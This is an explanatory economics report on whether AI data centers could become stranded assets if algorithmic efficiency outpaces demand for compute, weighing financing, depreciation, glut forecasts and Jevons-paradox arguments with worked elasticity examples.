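# Stranded AI data centers: what happens if algorithms become efficient faster than demand for computing grows

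## How an AI data center is paid for, and what would make it stranded

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of specialized chips and supplies the electricity and cooling to run them around the clock. Companies use the chips to train AI models and then to run the finished models for users, known as inference. Both require computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in operations and customers often rent by the chip-hour.

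Spending on these sites is rising fast. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, four of the giant cloud and internet companies known as hyperscalers, passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. But researchers keep finding better algorithms, so the same AI task takes less compute than it did a year earlier. If that continues, customers may need much less equipment than the owners planned for. Economists would call the surplus a stranded asset, one that loses much of its value before the end of its planned life because technology, demand or law has changed. Other observers expect cheaper AI to attract enough new use to keep the chips busy.

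### What the money buys

The equipment comes in three layers that age at very different speeds. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, prices each layer for a typical 200-megawatt training campus, which uses as much electricity as about 170,000 American homes.

Most of the money, about $5.6 billion, goes on the first layer, the chips and servers. The campus has room for some 1,170 racks (cabinets) of Nvidia's GB300 system, each holding 72 chips, for a total of about 84,000 chips. The building, with its cooling and electrical gear, costs about $2.2 billion. The power connection, including substations and grid upgrades, adds $0.4 billion. The total is roughly $8.2 billion, or $41 million per megawatt.

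Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites a McKinsey projection with a different split of 60 percent for computing hardware, 25 percent for power and cooling and 15 percent for construction. Much of the difference probably comes from which category each analyst counts cooling under. The building may also be getting more expensive. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure works out at $11 million per megawatt, while *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis by Lee and Greenbaum (2026), reports $15–20 million for the next generation of sites. At those prices the same 200-megawatt building would cost $3–4 billion.

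Lee and Greenbaum put the life of an AI chip at four to six years, that of a building at about 20 and that of power equipment at 25 or more. If each cost is spread evenly over its lifetime, with five years for the IT equipment, the campus uses up about $1.1 billion of IT equipment a year, $110 million of building and $16 million of power equipment. The IT equipment makes up two-thirds of the purchase price but nine-tenths of the yearly depreciation. The building has to house about four generations of chips over its life.

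### Who owns, who rents and who lends

Hyperscalers used to own most of their data centers, but they now also lease them from property developers, infrastructure funds and real estate investment trusts, which are companies that own property and pass most of the income to shareholders. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. AI developers tend to rent. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest of them plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating in March 2026, as Van Nieuwerburgh noted in an earlier draft of the Brookings paper, so by renting the hyperscalers' machines they were in practice also relying on the hyperscalers' good credit.

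Even the hyperscalers have begun to run short of cash. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together made about $97 billion of capital investments in 2020. By 2025 they were investing more than $400 billion a year, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash their businesses generate. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), written for the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' own bank, also describes a shift from cash flow to debt. Morgan Stanley, whose figures the March draft quotes, expects hyperscalers' new computing needs to cost $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028, with outside investors supplying more than half. About $800 billion of that outside money would be private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks.

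Hyperscalers mostly pay for chips with their own money, while outside lenders finance buildings and power, often for 70 to 80 percent of the cost. Debt covers a larger share of Meta's Hyperion campus in the US. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion. If those assets lost a tenth of their value, the owners' stake would be gone. Meta rents the site back on a series of short leases and has promised to cover part of any shortfall if it leaves. At 2 gigawatts, $30 billion comes to $15 million per megawatt, close to the price of a building and its power alone, which suggests that the chips are a separate purchase.

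### The size of the bet

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 and will by then have started paying for another 118. The estimated cost over 2025–2032 is about $10.3 trillion, or 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. In Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), a podcast about the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh compared this with about 2.2 percent for the railroads in 1870–1890 and 1.1 percent for the telecom and internet boom, but warned that the historical figures do not all use the same method. Lee and Greenbaum estimated $7.6 trillion for 2026–2031, using forecasts of Nvidia's sales instead of planned sites.

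The $10.3 trillion estimate in effect assumes that efficiency gains and growth in demand will cancel out. Van Nieuwerburgh counts megawatts, not computing speed, and has the cost of each megawatt rise by 4 percent a year. In the podcast he granted that efficiency reduces the capacity a fixed workload needs, but said that cheaper computing also brings in far more work. A reader who expects one effect to outweigh the other has reason to doubt the total.

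*AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that a 10 percent return on such sums would take $3.7 trillion in annual revenue in the next six years. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that covering announced spending and financing costs and returning 12 percent would take $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue through 2030. Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion, as Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*. Both figures are forecasts, so the shortfall is not yet a loss. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters, "Sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply."

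### Idle, unprofitable, impaired, stranded

News reports tend to confuse idle assets with stranded ones. An idle asset is not in use, but it may only be waiting for power or a customer, and it can recover. In October 2026 Elon Musk predicted "a lot of stranded compute in partially complete data centers". *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported his remark alongside Gartner's forecast. Musk gave no details, but chips in an unfinished building are at first idle. They become stranded only if they lose most of their value during the wait.

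An unprofitable asset works but does not earn enough to cover its full cost, including interest and the purchase price. CoreWeave, which had $35 billion of debt, lost $626 million on revenue of $2.575 billion in the second quarter of 2026. An owner with losses like these still loses less by running the machines than by switching them off, as long as the rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep.

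An asset is impaired when its owner no longer expects to recover its recorded value and has to write it down. Lee and Greenbaum give the example of a $50,000 chip depreciated over five years, at $10,000 a year. After two years its recorded value is $30,000. If new chips have by then pushed rents so low that the old one is worth only $12,000, the owner would have to write off the other $18,000. Gartner warns that if providers keep spending at their present pace, over $3.5 trillion of their spending on AI equipment and buildings could be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030, though this is not a forecast of write-offs on that scale.

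Stranding is the economic loss, whether or not the accounts show it yet. A stranded chip may be running at full load but earning a fraction of the rent its owner planned on. Each layer can reach each condition in its own way.

| | Idle | Unprofitable | Impaired | Stranded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | No powered hall is ready, or no customer rents them | Rent covers electricity but not the purchase price and interest | The owner lowers its forecast of rent below the recorded value | Newer chips do the same work so cheaply that rents collapse years early |
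| Building and cooling | The shell waits for power, chips or a tenant | Rent falls short of the loan payments | The tenant leaves and the owner expects a lower rent from the next one | New racks need more power and cooling than the hall can supply, and a refit costs too much |
| Power connection | The substation is ready before the building | The site uses much less power than its owner pays to reserve | The owner writes it down along with a failing campus | The campus closes where nobody else needs so much electricity |

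The building is a riskier investment than its 20-year life implies. Lee and Greenbaum report that developers are finding that data centers designed less than two years ago may not have enough power and cooling for the next generation of chips. The power connection looks like the safest of the three for now, because large grid connections take years to obtain and a site that already has one is valuable to the next user.

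### Better algorithms and better chips

AI gets cheaper in two ways, which affect existing equipment differently. Algorithmic efficiency is the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, apart from any improvement in chips. It is mostly software, so an owner can usually load a better method onto a three-year-old chip as well as a new one, although some methods need memory or number formats that only recent chips have. Chip price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, improves only for people who buy the new hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, it has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

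Suppose a new algorithm lets every chip in the 200-megawatt campus do twice as many tasks an hour, and competition halves the price of a task. If customers then want twice as many tasks, the campus sells the same number of chip-hours for the same money. If they want three times as many, chips become scarce and rents go up. If they want only one and a half times as many, a quarter of the chip-hours go unsold. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in use that follows a one percent fall in price), not on the age of the chips.

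If algorithms stay the same but a new chip does twice the work for the same purchase price, the old chips still run as fast as before. But once the new chips are plentiful, customers can get the same work done elsewhere for about half the capital cost, so the owner of the old chips has to lower the rent, even during a boom. A shortage delays the cut, sometimes for years. At the recent pace of improvement, chips that an owner plans to run for five years would be competing before the end of their second year with chips that do the same work for half the capital cost.

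Better algorithms can strand all three layers together, but only if demand fails to keep up. Better chips strand the old chips, but may leave the building and its power connection as useful as before if the new racks fit. A fall in the price of an AI answer is therefore weak evidence of stranding unless we know how much of it came from software and how much from hardware. Owners also have to guess well ahead, because Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. It also finds that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Demand has to absorb those added chips as well as the gains from better algorithms.

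### Three views

One view is that algorithms will cut the need for compute faster than demand grows, leaving owners with capacity they can't rent at prices high enough to recover its cost. A second is that cheaper AI will attract so much extra use that the data centers stay full. Economists call this rebound effect the Jevons paradox when the extra use exceeds the saving. A third view, summed up by the title of Gradient Flow's *AI Can Win While Data Centers Lose*, is that AI will succeed and the machines will keep running, but many of the investors who paid for them will lose money. The disagreement is over how fast AI is getting cheaper, how strongly demand responds, how many years a chip stays worth running, and how long tenants have promised to pay.

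## The case that efficiency will leave data centers stranded

People who expect better algorithms to strand data centers mostly agree that AI is useful and will spread. They worry about timing. A company has to order a data center years before it can use it, and by opening day its customers may need far fewer chips for the same work. Several writers each supply part of the argument, which runs like this when put together:

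1. Companies order capacity years ahead, and to decide how much, they have to guess how much compute each task will take.
2. Compute per task is falling fast.
3. Buyers move to smaller, cheaper models once these are good enough for the job.
4. Each company builds because it fears falling behind its rivals, even if all of them suspect they are building too much.
5. So a large part of the capacity arrives after the need for it has shrunk.

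### Ordering early, needing less

In *What if We're Building too Much AI Infrastructure?*, Friedman argues that developers and lenders plan for 15 to 30 years as if AI will keep running the way it does now. Today's AI runs transformers, the neural-network design behind current language models, on Nvidia's graphics chips, or GPUs. Friedman gave that combination perhaps five to seven more years. If computing then became even ten times more efficient, the big campuses would have more cooling and grid capacity than any tenant needed, and Friedman expects they would end up like dead shopping malls. A reader replied that one of Chicago's largest data centers began around 1920 as a printing plant for catalogs and phone books, and that its heavy floors and ample power suited servers very well. That is a fair objection to the mall comparison, although a site's next user may pay far less than it cost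 to build.

The Brazilian businessman Semler (2026), in *Ricardo Semler on the prisoner's dilemma on data centers*, cites an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It halved about every 15 months, and at that pace it would fall 220-fold in ten years. But measuring at a fixed score overstates the case for stranding, because few customers in 2019 still wanted the image recognition of 2012.

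Builders expect algorithms to improve, so efficiency gains leave them with a surplus only if they come faster than planned. Suppose a company orders a site that takes two years to build. It expects compute per task to halve each year and customers to want four times as many tasks by opening day, so the site should open full. If compute per task instead falls to a third of its previous level each year, and the lower price brings in no extra work, the site opens 44 percent full.

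### When a cheaper model will do

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue that existing models are capable enough for almost all normal business uses. MacCarthy teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Klaus is a former US Energy Department official. They point to companies switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or using software that sends each task to a cheaper model when that model can handle it. Spending on Fable 5, which they describe as Anthropic's largest and priciest model, has leveled off at about 11 percent of the revenue from the company's tools.

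Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, sees the same caution in business spending. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports Kharazian's observation that the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest. Friedman gives the general rule: "If efficiency gains exceed workload expansion, centralized demand contracts." Semler illustrates the limit on demand with LED bulbs, which cut household energy use for lighting because nobody needs a hundred times more light.

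But the spending figures are weaker evidence than they look. Phillips reports that AI use surged while spending slowed, and attributes the lower prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A price war reduces what customers pay for an answer without reducing the chips needed to produce it. The slowdown is therefore better evidence of AI companies' revenue than of how much computing they use.

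### Why nobody slows down

Builders keep building even though they may all see this coming. The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had held back. Suppose two AI companies would each earn $10 billion if both waited, but only $5 billion if both built, because the market would have too much capacity. If only one built, it would take the other's customers and earn $15 billion, while the other would earn $2 billion. Each company earns more by building whatever its rival does, so both build and earn half of what they would have earned if both had waited.

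Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that if a company had no rivals in AI and was certain the technology would transform the world, it would build slowly, testing its cooling systems and collecting some revenue first. The venture capital firm thinks rivalry between Microsoft, Amazon and Google rules this out, because land, power and labor are scarce and a company that waits may not get them. It adds that overbuilding may be rational for the giants, since only companies that can survive big write-offs can keep competing. If so, smaller builders would be most at risk.

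In *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*, MacCarthy (2025) quotes the worry of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that a company that builds for superintelligence in five years will be out of position if it arrives in three. MacCarthy and Klaus think the public backlash against data centers could ease this worry, because companies don't have to fear a faster rival if none of them can build quickly. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026.

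### A glut, or the wrong buildings

In *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (October 2026), MacCarthy accepts that data centers are scarce now but calls the shortage temporary, arguing that investors are putting more money into construction than customers will support, as they did with railroads and early internet networks. MacCarthy expects the resulting contraction to be big enough to pull down share prices and the wider economy, and sees little that US policymakers can do to prevent it, since investors are free to invest where they like.

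Some of the evidence in the article suggests a shortage instead. MacCarthy cites a Morgan Stanley forecast in which demand for data center capacity reaches 56 gigawatts in 2027, against 51 gigawatts of new supply, and 86 gigawatts in 2028, against 68. If that forecast is right, the shortage will worsen through 2028, and a glut would have to come from sites that open in 2029 or later. MacCarthy's reasons have also changed. The 2025 article assumed that larger language models would stop getting much better, but models have kept improving since. By November 2026, MacCarthy was arguing that buyers no longer need the improvement.

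Semler thinks a building can lose its value even if demand never falls. Five years ago a conventional rack drew 5 to 10 kilowatts. AI racks now draw 100 to 250, and the property company JLL has seen proposals for 600. If each rack does ten times the work, customers can want more computing every year and still need less floor space. Semler concedes that making computing ten times cheaper might increase its use a hundredfold. Data centers as a whole would then stay necessary, but the current generation would not, because each is built around the chips of its day. Semler worries about towns left with buildings too specialized to become warehouses. One warning is a 54,000-square-foot former AT&T communications center in Nebraska that recently went on sale for $7.95 million.

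Unlike MacCarthy's argument, this version can hold even if demand rebounds strongly. It is also narrower, because it depends mainly on denser hardware that old halls cannot support and would leave the grid connection valuable. Semler himself expects power to replace land as the scarce resource.

### Gartner's missing revenue

The figures most often quoted in support of a glut come from Gartner, which estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 and expects them to earn at most $3.6 trillion. Gibson (2026) breaks down the $8.5 trillion in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*. AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, about $7 trillion in total. The rest is financing costs and a 12 percent return, which Gartner chose as the lowest that investors would accept.

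The expected revenue includes only the business and consumer AI sales that Gartner can attribute to the data centers, and it would cover about half of the spending alone. Gartner sees over $3.5 trillion of spending at risk by the end of 2030 because low returns on equipment that ages quickly would almost certainly force write-downs. If providers keep up their current pace, Gartner estimates that more than $4 trillion of asset value will be at risk through 2032.

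Neoclouds look the most exposed. Gartner expects customers to spend $66 billion on rented AI computing in 2027 and $174 billion in 2030. That is too little for most providers to recover their costs before new chips replace the current ones. Gartner predicts that over 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. Hyperscalers have other income, so they could carry losses for years.

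Much depends on the deadline. The $8.5 trillion is only $1.5 trillion more than the spending, so owners would apparently have to recover nearly all their money by the end of 2030, including what they spent that year on chips with at least four years of use left. Gartner does not expect the 12 percent return before the end of 2032, so owners might recover their money two years late. On the other hand, Gartner's list of costs leaves out electricity and staff.

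Other forecasters give owners different amounts of time to recover their investment, and their estimates of the revenue needed differ by a factor of nine. JP Morgan estimated in 2025 that $5 trillion of investment would need $650 billion of AI revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10 percent return. The consultancy Bain thinks the AI services market would have to pass $6 trillion a year to support annual spending of $1.5 trillion by 2031 (Cooter 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*).

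No step in Gartner's forecast involves compute per task. Given the same spending and revenue, the gap would be just as wide if algorithms stopped improving. Better algorithms could widen it by pushing prices down or narrow it by bringing in customers. The forecast therefore supports the idea that owners will lose money, but it doesn't show that efficiency will be the cause.

### The DeepSeek sell-off

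The efficiency argument had its first large market test on January 27, 2025. A week earlier, the Chinese startup DeepSeek had launched a free AI assistant that it said used less data and cost a fraction as much as its rivals. Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value that day, the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street history (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). Its shares fell just under 17 percent, and the Philadelphia index of chipmakers fell 9.2 percent, the most since March 2020 (The Standard, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*).

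Power and infrastructure companies fell too. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) put their combined losses with the chipmakers at more than $1 trillion. Investors seem to have reasoned that cheaper models would need fewer chips and therefore less electricity. Nvidia drew the opposite conclusion the same day and praised DeepSeek's model as an example of "Test Time Scaling", according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). This means letting a model compute for longer on each answer, which keeps more chips in use.

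Chip orders then went up. Nvidia's data center revenue reached $89.0 billion in the quarter ending July 26, 2026, up 117 percent from a year earlier, according to Software Strategies Blog. Anyone who sold in January 2025 because efficiency would soon cut chip orders was wrong for at least 18 months. The episode is weaker evidence against a later glut, because chip sales measure what companies are building, not whether it will be profitable. Companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma would also have kept ordering.

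A second fall in stock prices began in October 2026. Petrov's *AI Stock Crash* (2026) reported that by November 20 the Nasdaq was 18 percent below its October 6 record, while prices for graphics cards and memory were still rising. MacCarthy and Klaus interpreted the crash as investors recognizing overinvestment, though others blamed the Democrats' election victories and the regulation they might bring. Around the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" in Nvidia's chips. Unlike the fall of January 2025, this one was not caused by a single leap in efficiency.

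### What would have to be true

The argument holds only if compute per task falls faster than builders planned for and faster than the number of tasks grows. It also requires that AI companies not spend the savings on more computing, and that builders be unable to cancel or delay much of what they have ordered. Some orders look firm. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over the coming decade on infrastructure with six partners. But developers canceled $260 billion of data center projects in 2026, according to a count by the news site Heatmap that MacCarthy cites.

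The weakest premise is that buyers who move to cheaper models will use less computing in total. Buyers are moving to cheaper models, but a company that switches to one costing a tenth as much may well give it twenty times the work. Google's use of tokens, the chunks of text by which companies meter AI, grew about 330-fold between May 2024 and May 2026. Chip use grew by less, because tokens from small models take less computing than tokens from large ones, but the rise still leaves a lot of room for efficiency gains before total use would shrink.

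The premises about rivalry and good-enough models are also in tension. A company that builds data centers because it fears its rivals will probably keep its chips busy training larger models for the same reason. The risk of stranding is greatest if the race ends, or the money for it runs out, after companies have placed their orders but before the sites open.

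## The case that cheaper AI will keep data centers full

People who expect data centers to stay full agree that AI is getting cheaper quickly. They think lower prices will increase demand, because jobs that were too expensive to give to an AI last year become worth giving to one this year. The idea goes back to a Victorian argument about coal.

### Jevons and the steam engine

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using fuel more economically increases the total amount used. Many people in Britain worried at the time that the country would run short of cheap coal, and optimists replied that better engines and furnaces would make the supply last.

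In Jevons's argument, the coal that an industry burns equals the number of works times the average tons each one burns. When ironmakers learn to smelt with less coal, their profits rise, new investors enter the trade, iron gets cheaper and customers buy more of it. If each furnace burns half as much coal, the industry burns more in total once the number of furnaces has more than doubled. He expected this to happen eventually. Even where it did not, cheaper iron would make other industries grow, and they would burn more coal too.

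Jevons also noticed that a machine can be so wasteful that nobody runs it. Savery's early steam engine lost so much heat that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Over the next century or so, engineers made engines ten to fifteen times as efficient, and steam came to drain mines, pump water to towns and drive factories. But Jevons did not apply the argument to home fires, which burned about a third of the country's coal. He thought that if households cut back, most of the coal they saved would be left for later generations.

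British coal production peaked in 1913 (Fix 2024), almost half a century after Jevons's book came out. That fits his prediction, but Britain's population and trade were also growing, so the timing does not prove that efficiency caused the rise. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

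### From coal to chips

On January 27, 2025, the day of the DeepSeek sell-off, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that AI's use would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient (Fortune, 2025). The next month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Three Observations* that "lower prices lead to much more use". Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, explained why in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026): "When the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing."

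Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, recalled in a shareholder letter quoted by Newsio that cheaper cloud computing had led customers to "more absolute infrastructure spend". Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw the same thing happening with AI in June 2026. The price of a token had fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023, but spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

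Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon all stand to lose billions of dollars if cheaper AI does not increase demand for computing. *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong*, an article written soon after Nadella's post, calls the logic self-serving but grants it "a ring of truth". *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025), an IEEE Micro column published on Digitopoly, makes a more modest claim than Nadella's. It says Jevons showed only that nobody should assume efficiency will reduce the use of chips: "Net input usage could plausibly go up or down." The direction depends on how strongly customers respond to the price.

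### When extra use outweighs the saving

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for each task by a factor of *g*, so that *g* = 3 means a task takes a third as much as before. Suppose also that competition makes the price of a task fall by the same factor. If demand has a constant price elasticity *e*, customers will want *g*^*e* times as many tasks. Each task takes 1/*g* as much compute, so the total compute they use changes by a factor of

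*g*^*e* × 1/*g* = *g*^(*e* − 1)

When *e* is exactly 1, the extra tasks use up the whole saving. Above 1, compute use rises, which is the Jevons paradox. Below 1, some of the saving remains, which Hull and Sattath (2026) call a partial rebound. Their paper, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, cites studies that put the elasticity for cloud computing between about 0.5 and 1.2, so the figure for AI could plausibly be above or below 1.

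Builders are also adding chips. Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, which implies that installed compute will grow at about that rate if the trend lasts. The table uses *g* = 3 a year and shows how much demand would have to grow for reasons other than price to keep all the installed compute busy.

| Elasticity | Compute use after one year, from cheaper tasks alone | Growth needed for other reasons to fill 2.5 times the supply |
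|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Falls 28% | 3.5-fold |
| 1.0 | No change | 2.5-fold |
| 1.2 | Rises 25% | 2-fold |

Even with an elasticity of 1.2, lower prices would fill only a small part of the new capacity. They could fill all of it only if elasticity were about 1.8, well above anything the cloud studies found. So the Jevons paradox alone cannot keep data centers full at the present pace of building. Demand must also grow at unchanged prices, because more people learn to use AI or because models become able to do new jobs.

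Better chips help somewhat because they make a task cheaper without reducing the number of operations it takes. If rents fall in line with the 49 percent yearly improvement in chip price-performance, on top of the gain from algorithms, compute use falls by only 5 percent with an elasticity of 0.7 and doubles with an elasticity of 1.2. But falling rents hurt owners of older chips.

### Three ways to use up the saving

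The most obvious way for demand for computing to grow is for more people to use AI. In January 2026 Microsoft chief Satya Nadella sounded less certain than a year earlier, warning that AI could turn out to be a bubble unless its use spread beyond big technology companies and rich countries, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). But growth from new users is limited, because OpenAI alone already has more than a billion active users. If everyone on Earth used AI as much as they do, demand would rise about eightfold. Supply growing 2.5-fold a year would match that increase in less than two and a half years.

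Existing users would therefore each have to use much more compute. Some of the increase comes as they get used to the product. Six months after signing up for ChatGPT, people send about 50 percent more messages a day and use it for about twice as many kinds of work. But harder tasks probably have a larger effect. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before answering, and AI agents may run for hours, checking and redoing their work. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for this kind of computing has "no natural saturation point" as long as more compute gives better results.

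That claim is too strong, since a better result also has to be worth its price. Long reasoning gets cheaper too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored roughly the same on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model from April 2025 used about 43 million tokens, while one from December 2025 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps. But each of these tasks eventually becomes cheap as well, so customers have to keep moving on to harder ones for data centers to stay full.

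AI developers can also spend the savings themselves, on larger training runs and more research. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, which means each equal step up takes several times as much compute as the one before. But a developer with a fixed budget would still rent the same amount of compute, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1. Filling new data centers this way therefore takes bigger budgets, which depend on investors' patience. Jassy expects running models to make up "the overwhelming majority of future AI cost", according to CRN's *Andy Jassy*, which would leave training a small share.

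Some evidence suggests that AI companies do use up the savings from greater efficiency. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, cites a 2022 finding by Meta that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains prompted new uses. Meta was growing quickly at the time, so we can't tell from this finding how much of the rise would have happened without the efficiency gains.

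### When sellers keep the saving

The formula assumes that the price of a task falls as fast as its cost. Suppose that compute per task falls to a third but sellers only halve the price. With an elasticity of 1.2, customers buy 2.3 times as many tasks, and compute use falls by 23 percent. It would rise by 25 percent if the price also fell to a third.

Sellers might hold on to the saving for two reasons, market power and congestion. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) adds a premium for each to the basic running cost in its formula for the price of AI. The market-power premium grows with the seller's share of the market. The congestion premium grows as the seller runs out of capacity, and is five times as high when the chips are 90 percent busy as when they are half busy.

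The congestion premium is only a minor problem for the rebound view, because a seller with customers waiting can use an efficiency gain to serve more of them without cutting its price, and its chips stay busy. Google and Amazon were in this position in mid-2026, when the heads of both companies reported that they could not meet demand. Market power is a bigger problem, because a seller with few rivals can serve the same customers with fewer chips and keep the savings.

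Some prices are currently falling faster than costs. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, while the software improvements it described had reduced the cost of serving its models by 20 percent. Phillips observed that prices for AI tokens and for rented chips moved in opposite directions during 2026. If compute per task falls to a third but a price war cuts the price to a fifth, compute use rises slightly even with an elasticity of 0.7. Price wars can therefore fill data centers for a while, though someone has to cover the losses.

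Customers who want the best model may not see lower prices. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) distinguishes the price of a fixed level of ability, which falls sharply every year, from the cost of running the newest models. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 5.

### When customers have had enough

Demand can become less elastic as the price falls, so an elasticity measured at one price may not hold at a lower one. The best modern bulbs give about 1,800 times as much light per watt as a Babylonian oil lamp, and *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* uses lighting as an example of the Jevons paradox. Semler used LED bulbs to make the opposite point, that households with enough light keep the savings. Both can be right, because people who had little light used much more as it became cheaper, but people who already leave lights on in empty rooms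 have little use for more.

Hull and Sattath use a straight-line demand curve, on which elasticity falls as the price falls. If elasticity starts at 1.2 and both compute per task and price per task fall to a third of their original levels, customers want only 1.8 times as many tasks, so compute use falls by 40 percent. A forecast that assumed elasticity stayed at 1.2 would have predicted a 25 percent rise.

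Investors already disagree about whether this is happening. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, finds evidence for both outcomes, while Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, points to falling elasticity among the developers who buy models through the marketplace OpenRouter. New uses can still replace saturated ones, as Jevons expected with coal, so the outcome depends on whether they arrive as fast as existing uses become saturated.

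### When new uses take too long

Jevons wrote that the extra furnaces would "eventually" outweigh the saving, which sometimes took decades. James Watt, who died in 1819, had said that steam could pull a plough, but in 1865 Jevons still described the steam plough as on the verge of paying for itself.

Chip owners can't wait years for demand to recover. If companies take two years to redesign their work around cheaper AI, a chip with a planned life of five years will have spent 40 percent of it in a weak market. Suppose the price elasticity of demand is only 0.3 in the first year, while customers are still deciding how to respond to the lower price. A threefold gain in efficiency would then cut compute use by more than half. Elasticity might later reach 1.2, and compute use might then recover, but loan payments would fall due in the meantime.

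Friar acknowledges that demand changes much faster than companies can build. OpenAI responds by tying the progress of its projects to technical and commercial milestones, which gives it some room to slow down.

### When compute is not the main cost

Companies that use AI pay for computing and also for people to connect the model to their systems, check its work and answer for its mistakes. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses using AI to evaluate things, argues that the rebound depends on the total cost of a usable result. Cheaper computing may add little work if review costs more than the AI does, if the law requires a professional to decide, or if people do not trust the answer.

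Compute use can fall sharply when computing is a small share of a task's cost. Suppose computing makes up 20 percent of the cost and staff time the other 80. If more efficient algorithms cut the computing needed per task to a third, the whole task becomes only 13 percent cheaper. Even if demand for tasks has a price elasticity of 1.2, customers buy 19 percent more of them, and compute use falls by 60 percent.

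The best reply in defense of the rebound view uses the same arithmetic. If models become reliable enough to need little checking, the 80 percent shrinks as well, and the task becomes much cheaper than more efficient algorithms alone could make it. Friar makes a similar point, noting that a stronger model can cost less overall than a cheap one that needs repeated attempts and human help. Reliability therefore matters more than token prices for keeping data centers full, at least in jobs where people still check the work.

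### What economic models of compute demand assume

Zhang and Zhang have a theory of why elasticity might be above 1. When tokens get cheaper, companies sell more of whatever they make with AI. They also redesign their AI agents to reason longer, remember more and use more tools, so each unit of output takes more tokens. If a 1 percent price cut raises output by 0.5 percent and tokens per unit of output by 0.7 percent, the total elasticity is 1.2.

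This explains how demand could be elastic even if customers want only a little more of the final product. But the paradox appears in the model only if companies redesign their agents enough, and the paper does not measure whether they do. It tests the idea with a simulation built on the same mechanisms as the theory, so the results could hardly have contradicted it.

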